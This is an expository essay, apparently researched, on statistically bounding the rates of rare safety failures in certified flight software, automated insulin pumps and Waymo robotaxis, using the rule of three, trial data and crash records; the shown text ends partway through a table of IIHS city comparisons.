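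An experiment can show that versions of ordinary reliability fail dependently, but Butler and Finelli show why none could establish that even a better-separated set is independent at the level flight control requires. Suppose each version fails once in $10^5$ hours and two versions fail together once in $10^7$ hours. A test lasting 100 years, or 876,000 hours, would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. The engineers would probably accept independence and calculate a system failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher. To rule this out, they would have to show directly that joint failures are rarer than the system's limit, which would again take billions of hours of testing.

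Under current US guidance, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The guidance lists errors in requirements and design among the possible common causes.

### The service record, and credit for design

These calculations date from the early 1990s, and airliners that rely on software have flown ever since. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with the 1992 version of DO-178 and its successor. In that time, they write, investigators ascribed no loss of a passenger aircraft to certified software that failed to implement its requirements. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, likewise reports no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178.

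This is a zero-event result over about 1.5 billion flight hours, assuming 30 years at 50 million jet flight hours a year, a figure from the early 2010s. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per flight hour for all the certified software on an aircraft together. The bound is rough, because it pools hundreds of different programs and some of the older aircraft carried software from before 1992. But it suggests that the industry as a whole has come close to a level that Butler and Finelli thought no one could demonstrate by experiment. They were right about the timing, since the evidence came only after decades of passenger service, and a new program has no flight hours of its own.

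The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down as far as the trim would go. Daniels and Tudor exclude both crashes because the software did what its requirements specified, and they identify flawed requirements as the main weakness in aviation software. A count of how often software brings down an aircraft would include both.

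In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that the basic message of their paper from twenty years earlier still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but confidence in the results was then limited by other doubts, such as whether the simulator behaves like the aircraft and whether the program that checks the answers is right. They argued that the limit on what can be demonstrated depends on the system and on what evidence its makers can collect, and rejected a common reading of their work, that no one can ever demonstrate better than $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$.

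If they rewrote the paper, they added, they would put more emphasis on how much confidence a claim deserves, given the doubts about its evidence and assumptions. This also affected how they saw good design practice. In 1993 they had treated it as weak evidence for a low failure rate. By 2011 they saw it as evidence for something else, that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If $q$ is the probability that it is fault-free, then

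$$P(\text{no failure}) = q + (1-q)\,P(\text{no failure} \mid \text{faulty}) \;\geq\; q,$$

however long the software runs. A confidence of 90% that a program is fault-free thus gives a 1,000-aircraft fleet at least a 90% chance of completing its 30 years without a failure, about what $10^{-9}$ per hour would give it. Nobody has to demonstrate one failure in a billion hours to reach that figure. Flight tests add to it, since a program with a frequent fault would probably have failed in them. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* describes how to combine the two kinds of evidence, and conservative Bayesian inference, which returns with self-driving cars, is a cautious way to do so.

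The remaining difficulty is justifying the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper considered a development method that had succeeded on all of $n$ previous projects. If we assume no prior knowledge of the method, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so 90% requires eight successes, each on a project much like the new one and confirmed by long service. In 2011 they complained that the industry was not collecting this evidence. For instance, nobody recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false.

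### Failures that do not become accidents

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, starts by noting that accidents are much rarer than the bounds from testing imply. Suppose testing can show only that each system fails less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 critical systems on every aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that bound would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year. Worldwide, there were about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes.

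Part of the explanation may be that most software failures do not destroy the aircraft, because a backup or the pilot takes over. Bishop assumes that one dangerous failure in 1,000 leads to an accident. Experiments suggest to him that differently written backup software stops at most 99 failures in 100, and he estimates that a pilot under stress might stop nine in ten of the rest. With one accident per 1,000 failures, the bound falls from $10^{-4}$ failures per hour to $10^{-7}$ accidents per hour, which is still 100 times too high.

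His second step uses the fact that a repair to one aircraft's software can go to the whole fleet. Let $p_{\text{fix}}$ be the probability that engineers find and correctly repair a fault after it causes a failure. On average the fault then causes $1/p_{\text{fix}}$ failures before it disappears. If $N$ is the number of dangerous faults and $p_{\text{acc}}$ the probability that a failure becomes an accident, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

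$$\frac{N\,p_{\text{acc}}}{p_{\text{fix}}}.$$

With one fault, $p_{\text{acc}} = 0.001$ and $p_{\text{fix}} = 0.1$, the expected totals for the fleet are ten failures and 0.01 accidents. These totals don't depend on the failure rate or the fleet's size, as long as the fleet is grounded during each attempted repair. If the fleet keeps flying and a repair takes three months, the expected totals in Bishop's example are 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

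Bishop divides the 0.021 accidents by 16 million operating hours to get $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ accidents per hour, close to the aviation limit. But his own formula for a fleet that grows by ten units a month for five years gives about 8 million hours, which raises the rate to about $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$. His argument still holds, because the rate without repairs would be much higher, at $10^{-7}$ per hour.

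The low figure is an average over the life of the fleet. At first the accident rate could be as high as $10^{-7}$ per hour, so early passengers would bear more of the risk. Bishop acknowledges that regulators did not accept arguments of this kind. He suggests using the argument to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. Even if that claim is wrong, there is about a 98% chance that the fault never causes an accident.

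That reassurance depends heavily on $p_{\text{acc}}$. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the pilots did not recover the aircraft, and the second crash came 19 weeks after the first with the same requirement still in the software. If every failure became an accident and $p_{\text{fix}}$ stayed at 0.1, Bishop's formula would allow ten accidents from a single fault, even if the fleet were grounded during each repair.

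## Automated insulin delivery: frequent small crossings and rare severe ones

Automated insulin delivery systems cross their safety threshold so often that a typical user spends about 20 minutes a day beyond it. Nearly all of these crossings pass without an emergency, but a few leave the user unconscious. Those severe crossings are as hard to count in a trial as dangerous failures of flight software, which usually don't occur during testing.

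People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures and coma. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm works out a dose, and a pump delivers it. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still orders doses for meals. The algorithm can stop the pump when glucose is falling, but it can't remove insulin already in the body.

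The system has to keep glucose above 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and, most importantly, above 54. Since 2019, guidelines have advised people with type 1 diabetes to spend less than 4% of their time below 70 and less than 1% below 54, as Canha, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) note in *Time below range alone is insufficient to identify severe hypoglycaemia risk*.

### Three ways to count a low

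**Time below range** is the percentage of sensor time spent under a glucose limit. A **low-glucose event** is a separate episode, which under the international definition begins when readings stay below 54 mg/dL for 15 minutes and ends when they have been back at 70 mg/dL or more for 15 minutes. *Continuous glucose monitoring demonstrates low risk of clinically significant hypoglycemia* applies this definition to patients in Africa. **Severe hypoglycaemia** has no glucose threshold and is defined as a low that leaves someone too impaired to recover without another person's help.

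These measures can rank two systems differently. Suppose the glucose of pump A's user falls below 54 mg/dL three times a week for 20 minutes each time, and that of pump B's user once a week for 90 minutes. Pump A's user spends less time below 54 (0.6% of the week against 0.9%) but has three times as many events. Neither figure is enough to tell which pump causes more severe hypoglycaemia, because that also depends on how deep the lows go and whether the user notices them in time to eat. If a few of A's short lows are very deep and happen during sleep, A could be the more dangerous pump.

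The number of events also depends on how long an episode must last to be counted. *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* describes a dataset with 6,010 episodes below 70, of which 1,368 lasted less than 15 minutes according to its table. (The paper's text swaps the short and long episodes.) A 15-minute minimum would therefore remove 23% of the episodes without any change in the patients' glucose.

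### A six-month trial with no severe events

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) reported a trial of automated insulin delivery in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They recruited 168 people aged 14 to 71 with type 1 diabetes at seven American university centres. They randomly assigned 112 to Control-IQ, an automated system made by Tandem Diabetes Care, and 56 to a control group that used a pump and a sensor without the automation. All 168 completed the 26-week trial.

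| | Automated group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 112 | 56 |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 71% | 59% |
| Time below 70 | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| Time below 54 | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| Low-glucose events per week (median) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 0 |
| Person-days of follow-up | 20,571 | 10,285 |

After adjustment for baseline differences, automation reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 0.88 percentage points (two-sided 95% interval 0.57 to 1.19), or about 13 minutes a day. The evidence for fewer low-glucose events was weaker (P = 0.06), although the data came from the same sensors. The trial provides no comparison for severe hypoglycaemia.

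A hundred people are enough to measure time below range well. Its standard deviation across the 112 people in the automated group was 1.15 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is $1.15/\sqrt{112} = 0.11$ points. The estimate is therefore 1.58%, with an interval of roughly 1.4% to 1.8%.

The same people provide little information about severe events. Their 20,571 days come to 56.3 person-years, and the exposure form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of $3.00/56.3$, or 5.3 severe events per 100 person-years. The automation was typically active 90% of the time, so exposure to the algorithm itself was nearer 51 person-years, which raises the bound to 5.9. For the control group, the bound is 10.6.

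The researchers calculated that 123 people would be enough to show a benefit in time spent with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They raised the number to 168 for a fuller safety assessment, which lowered the upper bound on the rate of severe events in the automated group from about 7.3 to 5.3 per 100 person-years. Lowering it to 1 per 100 person-years would have required 300 person-years without an event, or about 600 people using the automated system for six months.

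Nor can anyone calculate a prevention rate for severe events from this trial, because the control group, which would show how many to expect without the system, had none. This is a little surprising, because 7 of the 168 participants had had severe hypoglycaemia in the year before they enrolled. At that rate, three or four participants would have had an event during the six months. Luck may explain the absence, but regular calls and visits from the researchers, and new sensors for people who had not used one, may also have protected both groups.

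The participants also differed from the wider population of people with diabetes. At enrolment, 70% already used a glucose sensor, and 62% of those in the automated group who reported their household income had at least $100,000. Canha and colleagues found that severe hypoglycaemia was more common among socially vulnerable patients, so the trial probably included too few of the people most at risk.

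### Millions of readings from 112 people

With a reading every five minutes, each person in the automated group produced about 51,000 readings, and the group produced about 5.7 million. If these were independent trials, the standard error for time below 70 would be 0.005 percentage points. The actual standard error is about 20 times larger, so the 5.7 million readings estimate this average only as precisely as about 13,000 independent readings would, or fewer than 120 per person.

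One reason is that glucose changes slowly. In the predictive-alerts dataset, about 35,000 of 1.6 million readings (2.2%) were below 70. These made up 6,010 episodes, so another low reading followed a low one about 83% of the time. The other reason is that people differ in their habits, bodies and skill with the pump. A second year of data from the same 112 people would describe them more precisely without adding anyone to the sample.

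Severe events aren't independent either. Canha and colleagues followed 848 French adults for a year, and 99 of them had at least one severe event. Of those 99, 41 had one, 35 had two or three, and 23 had more than three, so the 99 averaged at least two each. People with a severe event in the year before the study had about six times the odds of another.

This weakens the bound from the 2019 trial, which assumes that events occur at a constant rate across the whole group. Treating each person as one trial is safer. With 112 people and no events, the upper bound on the share of people who have a severe event within six months is 2.6%. If each affected person has two events on average, that corresponds to 10.5 events per 100 person-years, twice the bound calculated from exposure.

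### Sensor error around the limit

Glucose sensors are not exact. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a class of sensors for use with automated pumps, with accuracy requirements that it later wrote into federal regulations. Innolitics (2022), a medical-device consultancy, reproduces the text. The maker must calculate the percentage of all readings below 70 mg/dL that fall within 15 mg/dL of a comparison blood measurement. The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound on that percentage must exceed 85%.

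A lower bound of 85% on accurate readings is the same thing as an upper bound of 15% on inaccurate ones, so the rule makes the manufacturer pay for a small sample. If 90 of 100 low readings are accurate, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 84% and the sensor fails. With 180 of 200, also 90%, the bound is about 86% and it passes. (Both figures treat the readings as independent, which several readings from one person's sensor are not.)

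Even a reading that counts as accurate can be on the wrong side of the threshold. When the reading is 69, the actual blood glucose may be 84, which is harmless, or 54, which is the stricter limit.

False crossings usually outnumber missed ones, because glucose is more often just above 70 mg/dL than just below it. Suppose someone spends 3% of the day at 75 and 1% at 65, and otherwise stays well above the limit. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, 31% of the readings taken at 75 will fall below 70, and 31% of those taken at 65 will fall above it. The sensor adds 0.93 percentage points of false lows and misses 0.31 points of real ones, so it reports 1.62% of time below 70 when the true figure is 1%.

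Comparing two groups that use the same sensor removes much of this error. But an automated system also doses from the readings that researchers later use to judge it. When the sensor reads too high, the algorithm may keep giving insulin to someone whose glucose is already low, and no violation is recorded. The crossings the system is least able to prevent are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

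Finger-prick tests provide a separate but imperfect check. In the 2019 trial, a blood glucose measurement below 54 occurred on 0.63% of days in the automated group and 0.70% in the control group. But the automated group tested less often, with a median of 0.21 tests a day against 0.37, so it had fewer chances to detect low glucose.

### Newer trials and much larger datasets

Later trials have shown the same pattern. *Automated Insulin Delivery in Older Adults with Type 1 Diabetes* (Beck, Bzdick and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 82 people aged 65 or over used three kinds of pump for 12 weeks each, in random order. Time below 70 was 2.57% without automation, 1.58% with a hybrid system, and 1.67% with a simpler pump that only suspends insulin when it predicts a low, so suspension alone achieved most of the reduction. Severe hypoglycaemia affected 1–2% of participants with automation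 and 4% without, according to Washington State University's *New Tech for Managing Type 1 Diabetes is Effective for Older Adults*. In a group of 82, that is one or two people compared with three.

In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues tested automated delivery in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes for 13 weeks. The only severe event occurred in the automated group, which had about 53 person-years of exposure. The estimated rate is therefore 1.9 events per 100 person-years, with an upper bound of 8.9. *Efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children aged 2–6 years* (2026) reports another trial with no severe events.

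Pooling such trials still leaves wide uncertainty. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, combined four trials with 508 participants and estimated that severe hypoglycaemia was 1.70 times as likely with automation. The interval was 0.63 to 4.60, so automation might reduce the risk by about a third or more than quadruple it. For children under seven, *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 1.51, with an interval from 0.22 to 10.51. One of its three trials had no events in either group and was left out of the calculation, because its odds ratio would be zero divided by zero. Such a trial adds nothing to this kind of comparison, though it can still put a bound on each group's rate.

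Patient registries contain far more exposure. Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, studied 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg. About half used automated systems and half pumps with sensors but no automation. The median observation time was 1.6 years, which suggests about 22,000 person-years in total.

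| Events per 100 person-years | Automated | Not automated | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 5.59 | 6.63 | 0.84 (0.69 to 1.03) |
| Hypoglycaemic coma | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.68 (0.48 to 0.97) |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 | 1.81 (1.37 to 2.40) |

Even with this much data, the researchers could not establish a difference in severe hypoglycaemia. At these rates, the automated group would have had roughly 630 events and the other group 730. If the events had been independent, the interval would have been about 0.76 to 0.93, which excludes "no difference". The published interval is nearly twice as wide, probably because events cluster in the same people and the researchers weighted the data to make the groups comparable.

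The registry also showed an 81% higher rate of ketoacidosis with automation. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids that results from too little insulin, often when a tube or needle fails. The 2019 trial had one case in the automated group and none in the control group, too few to show whether automation affected the rate. Patients in the registry were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, a pump can't be judged by the lower glucose limit alone, because glucose would almost never fall below it if the pump delivered no insulin.

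More exposure does not help if people fail to report the events. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* (2025) covers more than 8,600 users of the automated system CamAPS FX and more than 500,000 days of use, and lists 11 severe hypoglycaemic events. That is a rate of 0.8 per 100 person-years, with an upper bound of 1.3. The registry's rate for automated systems is seven times the 0.8 estimate. The users may have been at lower risk, but unreported events probably explain much of the gap.

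### Can time below range stand in for severe events?

Researchers would need far fewer patients if they could treat a reduction in time below range as proof of fewer severe events. Canha and colleagues tested part of this idea by measuring time below range for two weeks, then asking the same people about severe events a year later.

| Time below 70 at the start | People with a severe event in the next year |
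|---|---|
| 1% or less | 12.1% |
| 1.1–3.9% | 10.2% |
| 4–6% | 10.6% |
| More than 6% | 14.6% |

People who met the 4% guideline were barely safer than those just above it. The ability to notice a low predicted severe events better. Of people with impaired awareness, 17.6% had a severe event, compared with 8.9% of those with normal awareness. Time below range seemed to matter only for people with impaired awareness. The odds of a severe event were 3.3 times as high for people with impaired awareness who spent more than 6% of their time below 70 as for people with normal awareness who spent 1% or less.

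The study could have missed a real link because two weeks of readings are a noisy measure of a whole year, participants reported their severe events from memory, and 1,079 people never completed the follow-up questionnaire.

*Time Below Range and Its Influence on Hypoglycemia Awareness and Severe Hypoglycemia* (Deshmukh, Wilmot and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Among 5,029 British patients, more time below 70 was associated with severe hypoglycaemia, and 97% of those who spent less than 3.95% of their time below 70 had had no severe event. The paper presents this as support for the 4% guideline. But only about 4% of all the patients had a severe event, as Canha and colleagues report, so declaring every patient safe would have been right about 96% of the time. Time below 70 may therefore do little to identify the patients in danger, even if its association with severe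 events is real.

For time below 70 to stand in for severe events in a trial, a treatment that reduces it must also reduce severe events by a predictable amount. A correlation between the two across patients isn't enough. In the 2019 trial, automation cut time below 70 by about 36%. If severe events fell in proportion, their rate ratio would be about 0.64, below the registry's entire interval of 0.69 to 1.03. The registry covered younger patients and other systems, so this is only a rough test, but it is evidence against a proportional reduction. Brown and colleagues also mention an earlier 12-week trial of a different system, in which time below 70 fell by 2.4 percentage points but five severe events still occurred in the automated group.

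The CamAPS FX data suggest why time below range can fail to track severe hypoglycaemia. Seven of the 11 severe events appeared to follow a manual overdose. An algorithm that suspends insulin early can trim many mild lows, but stopping the pump may not be enough if the user has just injected far too much insulin for a meal. Time below range consists mostly of the lows that automation handles well, so it is good evidence about those, but I would not accept it as a measure of severe hypoglycaemia without a direct count of severe events.

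### Failures after the trials

Near the end of the 2019 trial, in March of that year, the researchers found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. They suspended the automation for the 33 people still using it until an update was ready. No serious harm resulted, but nearly all of the trial's 56 person-years came from the faulty version. The corrected version had at most about four person-years of use before the trial ended, and four person-years without a severe event are compatible with a rate of 75 per 100 person-years.

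Later versions have had defects of their own. PlainRecalls' *t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists a recall that Tandem began in August 2025. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* reports that the pump's software could give an unexpected automatic dose, and so cause hypoglycaemia, when paired with a newer sensor, the Dexcom G7. The trial had used the same model of pump with the older G6, so adding more participants would not have exposed the fault.

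ItsRecalled describes another defect, which required an unusual sequence of events. If the sensor lost its connection and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software misjudged the trend and could deliver too much or too little insulin. Like the rare faults in flight software, this defect could go undetected through many hours of ordinary operation.

The largest reported harm came from a safety alarm that detects a blocked tube and suspends insulin delivery. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps, a newer model than the one in the trial, because the alarm could go off when nothing was blocked. Insulin then stops until the user responds. By 28 October the company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America (2026). The danger is high glucose, so time below range would not have revealed the problem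 and might have improved. The announcement doesn't give the number of pumps in use or how long people wore them, so it can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

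## Robotaxis: from the 275-million-mile calculation to the 2026 record

As with the recalled insulin pumps, outsiders usually have no exposure figure to compare with a robotaxi company's crash count. The main exception is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. It publishes the distance its cars drive with no human driver, which had reached 271.3 million miles across five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

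That is almost exactly the distance that two researchers had calculated ten years earlier as the minimum for showing that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers. But they assumed that nobody would die over that distance, and people have died in at least two crashes involving Waymo's cars.

### The calculation

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, started from the human record. American traffic killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial with that chance of a death, the number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is

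$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}.$$

The 275-million-mile calculation uses the rule of three again, this time to find the length of the test. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time of the calculation. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause a death about once in 3.7 million hours. The airliner limit of one failure in a billion hours is about 270 times stricter, and testing the same fleet against it would take millennia.

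The required mileage is far lower for more frequent events. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 3.9 million miles without an injury. For reported crashes, it gives 1.6 million miles without a crash.

### Why a 20% improvement takes billions of miles

Over 275 million miles, cars that are 20% safer than human drivers would be involved in 2.4 deaths on average, compared with 3.0 for human drivers. Chance alone moves the count by one or two, so no test over that distance can reliably detect a difference of 0.6 deaths.

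Let $h$ be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the whole test. The better car causes $0.8h$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8h}$. For the gap between the two to exceed 1.645 standard deviations (the one-sided 95% value), we need

$$0.2h > 1.645\sqrt{0.8h}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h > 54.$$

Human drivers cause 54 deaths in about 5 billion miles. After that distance, the car still has only an even chance of passing, because its own death count will be above its average about half the time. Kalra and Paddock raise that chance to 80% by replacing 1.645 with 2.487, which increases the required distance to 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. For a 5% improvement, the required distance is 215 billion miles.

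Large improvements are much easier to show. A car with a tenth of the human death rate has a 74% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If the test allows one death and runs for 435 million miles, the chance of passing is 92%. So the distance required depends mostly on how much better the car is, which nobody knew in 2016. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them, at least for deaths and injuries.

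### Deaths, fatal crashes and vehicles in fatal crashes

Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, objected that the RAND calculation counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes. One crash can kill several people, and the number killed depends on more than the driver. In 2015 the United States had 35,091 road deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. Counting crashes lowers the human rate to about 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and raises the required distance to about 290 million miles.

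A different mismatch of units matters more and works in the opposite direction. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars and divides by the miles of its own cars only, so the comparable human figure has to count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. Waymo gives an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash in police data.

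*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides the numbers for such a rate. On the surface streets of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is twice the figure that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts involvements in fatal crashes rather than deaths and partly because it excludes freeways. A fleet would need to drive 136 million miles without being involved in a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below this one.

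### Waymo's crashes up to June 2026

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on three main kinds of crash: those with a serious injury or a death, those in which an airbag opens in any vehicle, and those with any reported injury. These categories overlap and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table shows all five areas combined and, separately, the two with the fewest miles. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals use the two-sided exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its own rates.

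| Area and kind of crash | Crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Published reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas, 271.3 million miles: serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 | 95% |
| All areas: airbag | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| All areas: any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Austin, 21.1 million miles: serious injury or death | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.18) | 0.17 | 100% |
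| Austin: airbag | 5 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.55) | 2.32 | 90% |
| Austin: any injury | 11 | 0.52 (0.26 to 0.93) | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta, 8.6 million miles: serious injury or death | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.43) | 0.22 | 100% |
| Atlanta: airbag | 2 | 0.23 (0.03 to 0.84) | 2.77 | 92% |
| Atlanta: any injury | 7 | 0.81 (0.33 to 1.67) | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo had 3 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If we take the human rate as given, the true reduction is between 85% and 99% for serious crashes, between 77% and 85% for airbag crashes and between 79% and 85% for injury crashes. Even a small number of miles can provide strong evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo had 7 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 56, which already rules out any reduction smaller than 74%.

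Atlanta's 100% reduction in serious crashes is another matter. Human drivers would have had 1.9 serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, and a fleet that crashed at exactly the human rate would have a 15% chance of having none. The one-sided upper bound is 3.00/8.62, or 0.35 per million miles, which is about 60% above the human rate. Los Angeles and Austin also show a 100% reduction, from much longer distances:

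| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | What the clean record supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% | at least 70% below the human rate |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% | at least 16% below |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | no more than about 60% above |

A single crash can also change a percentage reduction of this kind greatly. With one serious crash by June, Atlanta's published reduction would have been 47%.

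Crashes since June may end two of the clean records. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that on 26 July a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so the pedestrian's injury could count even though the Waymo never touched her. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report on a September crash in the same city, in which an SUV on the wrong side of the road hit a Waymo and the SUV's driver alleged serious injuries. In October a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo, and two of the car's passengers alleged serious injuries, according to another report reproduced by The Machine Record. Each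 crash will count only if the police also classed the injury as incapacitating.

### How many fatal crashes?

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes, but other sources describe two in its reporting areas before July 2026. Humanoid Liability, a website on robot accidents, lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a self-driving car with nobody aboard. The other happened on 14 September 2025 in Tempe, near Phoenix. According to the company's account in Boing Boing (2025), a Waymo was turning right and had yielded to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. A second car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's report to the government on what appears to be the same crash.

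Waymo's totals limit how many more there can be. The category of serious injuries includes deaths, and it contains three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. At most one further fatal crash fits, unless Waymo failed to obtain a police report, in which case the crash gets the status "unknown" and stays out of the count. The number is therefore two, or possibly three. (A man also died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports, but that was after June and outside the five areas.)

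The rule of three extends to small counts. If the rate per mile is constant, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of events is 3.00 after observing none, 4.74 after one, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three. Dividing the limit by 271.3 million miles gives the upper bound on the rate.

| Fatal crashes | Estimate per 100 million miles | Upper bound | Miles needed to get below the human 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
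| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 136 million |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 215 million |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 286 million |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 | 352 million |

Human drivers would have been in six fatal crashes over this distance. With two fatal crashes, the best estimate of the fleet's rate is a third of the human rate, but the upper bound is slightly above the human rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes and a 15% chance of being in three or fewer. Waymo makes no claim about deaths, citing too few miles.

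The bound will probably cross the line soon. Waymo's total grew by 50.7 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that rate it would reach the 286 million miles needed with two fatal crashes about four weeks after the end of June. But a company that repeats the calculation with every release, and announces success the first time the bound is low enough, has more than a 5% chance of announcing it wrongly. The hospital cart's maker has the same problem if it runs batches of 20 until one is clean. Anyone testing the claim should fix the distance beforehand.

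Most of this does not address who caused the deaths. The Waymo in Tempe did nothing obviously wrong, and a count of only the fatal crashes that robotaxis caused might still be zero. Comparing that count with human driving would require a rate for fatal crashes that human drivers caused, and fault is much harder to establish for thousands of human drivers than for two robotaxi crashes.

### A second opinion from the insurers

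Most of the analysis so far depends on Waymo's choices about which crashes to count and what to compare them with. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, made its own choices for a preprint by Teoh and colleagues, which it published in July 2026.

Self-driving companies report far more than human drivers do, which makes their crash records difficult to compare. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required the companies to report crashes under a standing order, which until June 2025 covered any physical contact. In one reported case, a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police.

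The researchers collected 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, involved a human at the controls or weren't really crashes. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any case where they did not. They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 "maybe" reportable, and counted both groups.

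Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on how the crashes are sorted. The sample contained 372 driverless Waymo crashes of every size, and counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than human drivers report. Counting only the 25 that Teoh and colleagues confidently called reportable would give a rate 88% lower than the human one. They included every "maybe" as well, which raised Waymo's rate. They also found some support for their sorting in the federal record, which mentioned the police in 68% of the crashes they called reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest.

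The cities differed widely. The intervals below are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower (66% to 84% lower) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower (4% to 58% lower) |
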